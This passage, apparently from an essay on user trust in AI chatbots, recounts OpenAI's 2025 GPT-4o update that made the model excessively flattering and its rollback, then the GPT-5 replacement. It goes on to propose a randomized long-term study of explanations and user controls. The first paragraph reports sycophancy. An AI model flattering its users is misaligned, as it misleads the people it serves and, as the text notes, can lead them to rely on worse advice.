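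Two changes to ChatGPT in 2025 suggest how people react when a provider alters a system they already use. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model, and it became so flattering that many users complained publicly. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. In August, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. After many people objected, it soon restored GPT-4o for paying users.

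These episodes show that users can quickly notice a change in tone, and that some grow attached to behaviour they have learned to expect. They are poor evidence about trust in general, because the complaints came only from people who noticed the change and minded it. Others may have liked the flattery and relied on worse advice. A change in how a chatbot weighs an old memory would be much harder to notice than constant praise, and might cause no public complaints.

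To measure long-term effects properly, a company could randomly assign users to receive explanations, better controls, or both, then follow them for a year. It would need to record what they correct and whether those corrections last, as well as how satisfied they are. If Alice stops moving messages, the company could show her a few random ones from each folder and ask whether they are in the right place. If they are, she had good reason to stop checking. If several are wrong, the company can ask whether she had noticed and whether she had already tried to correct them.
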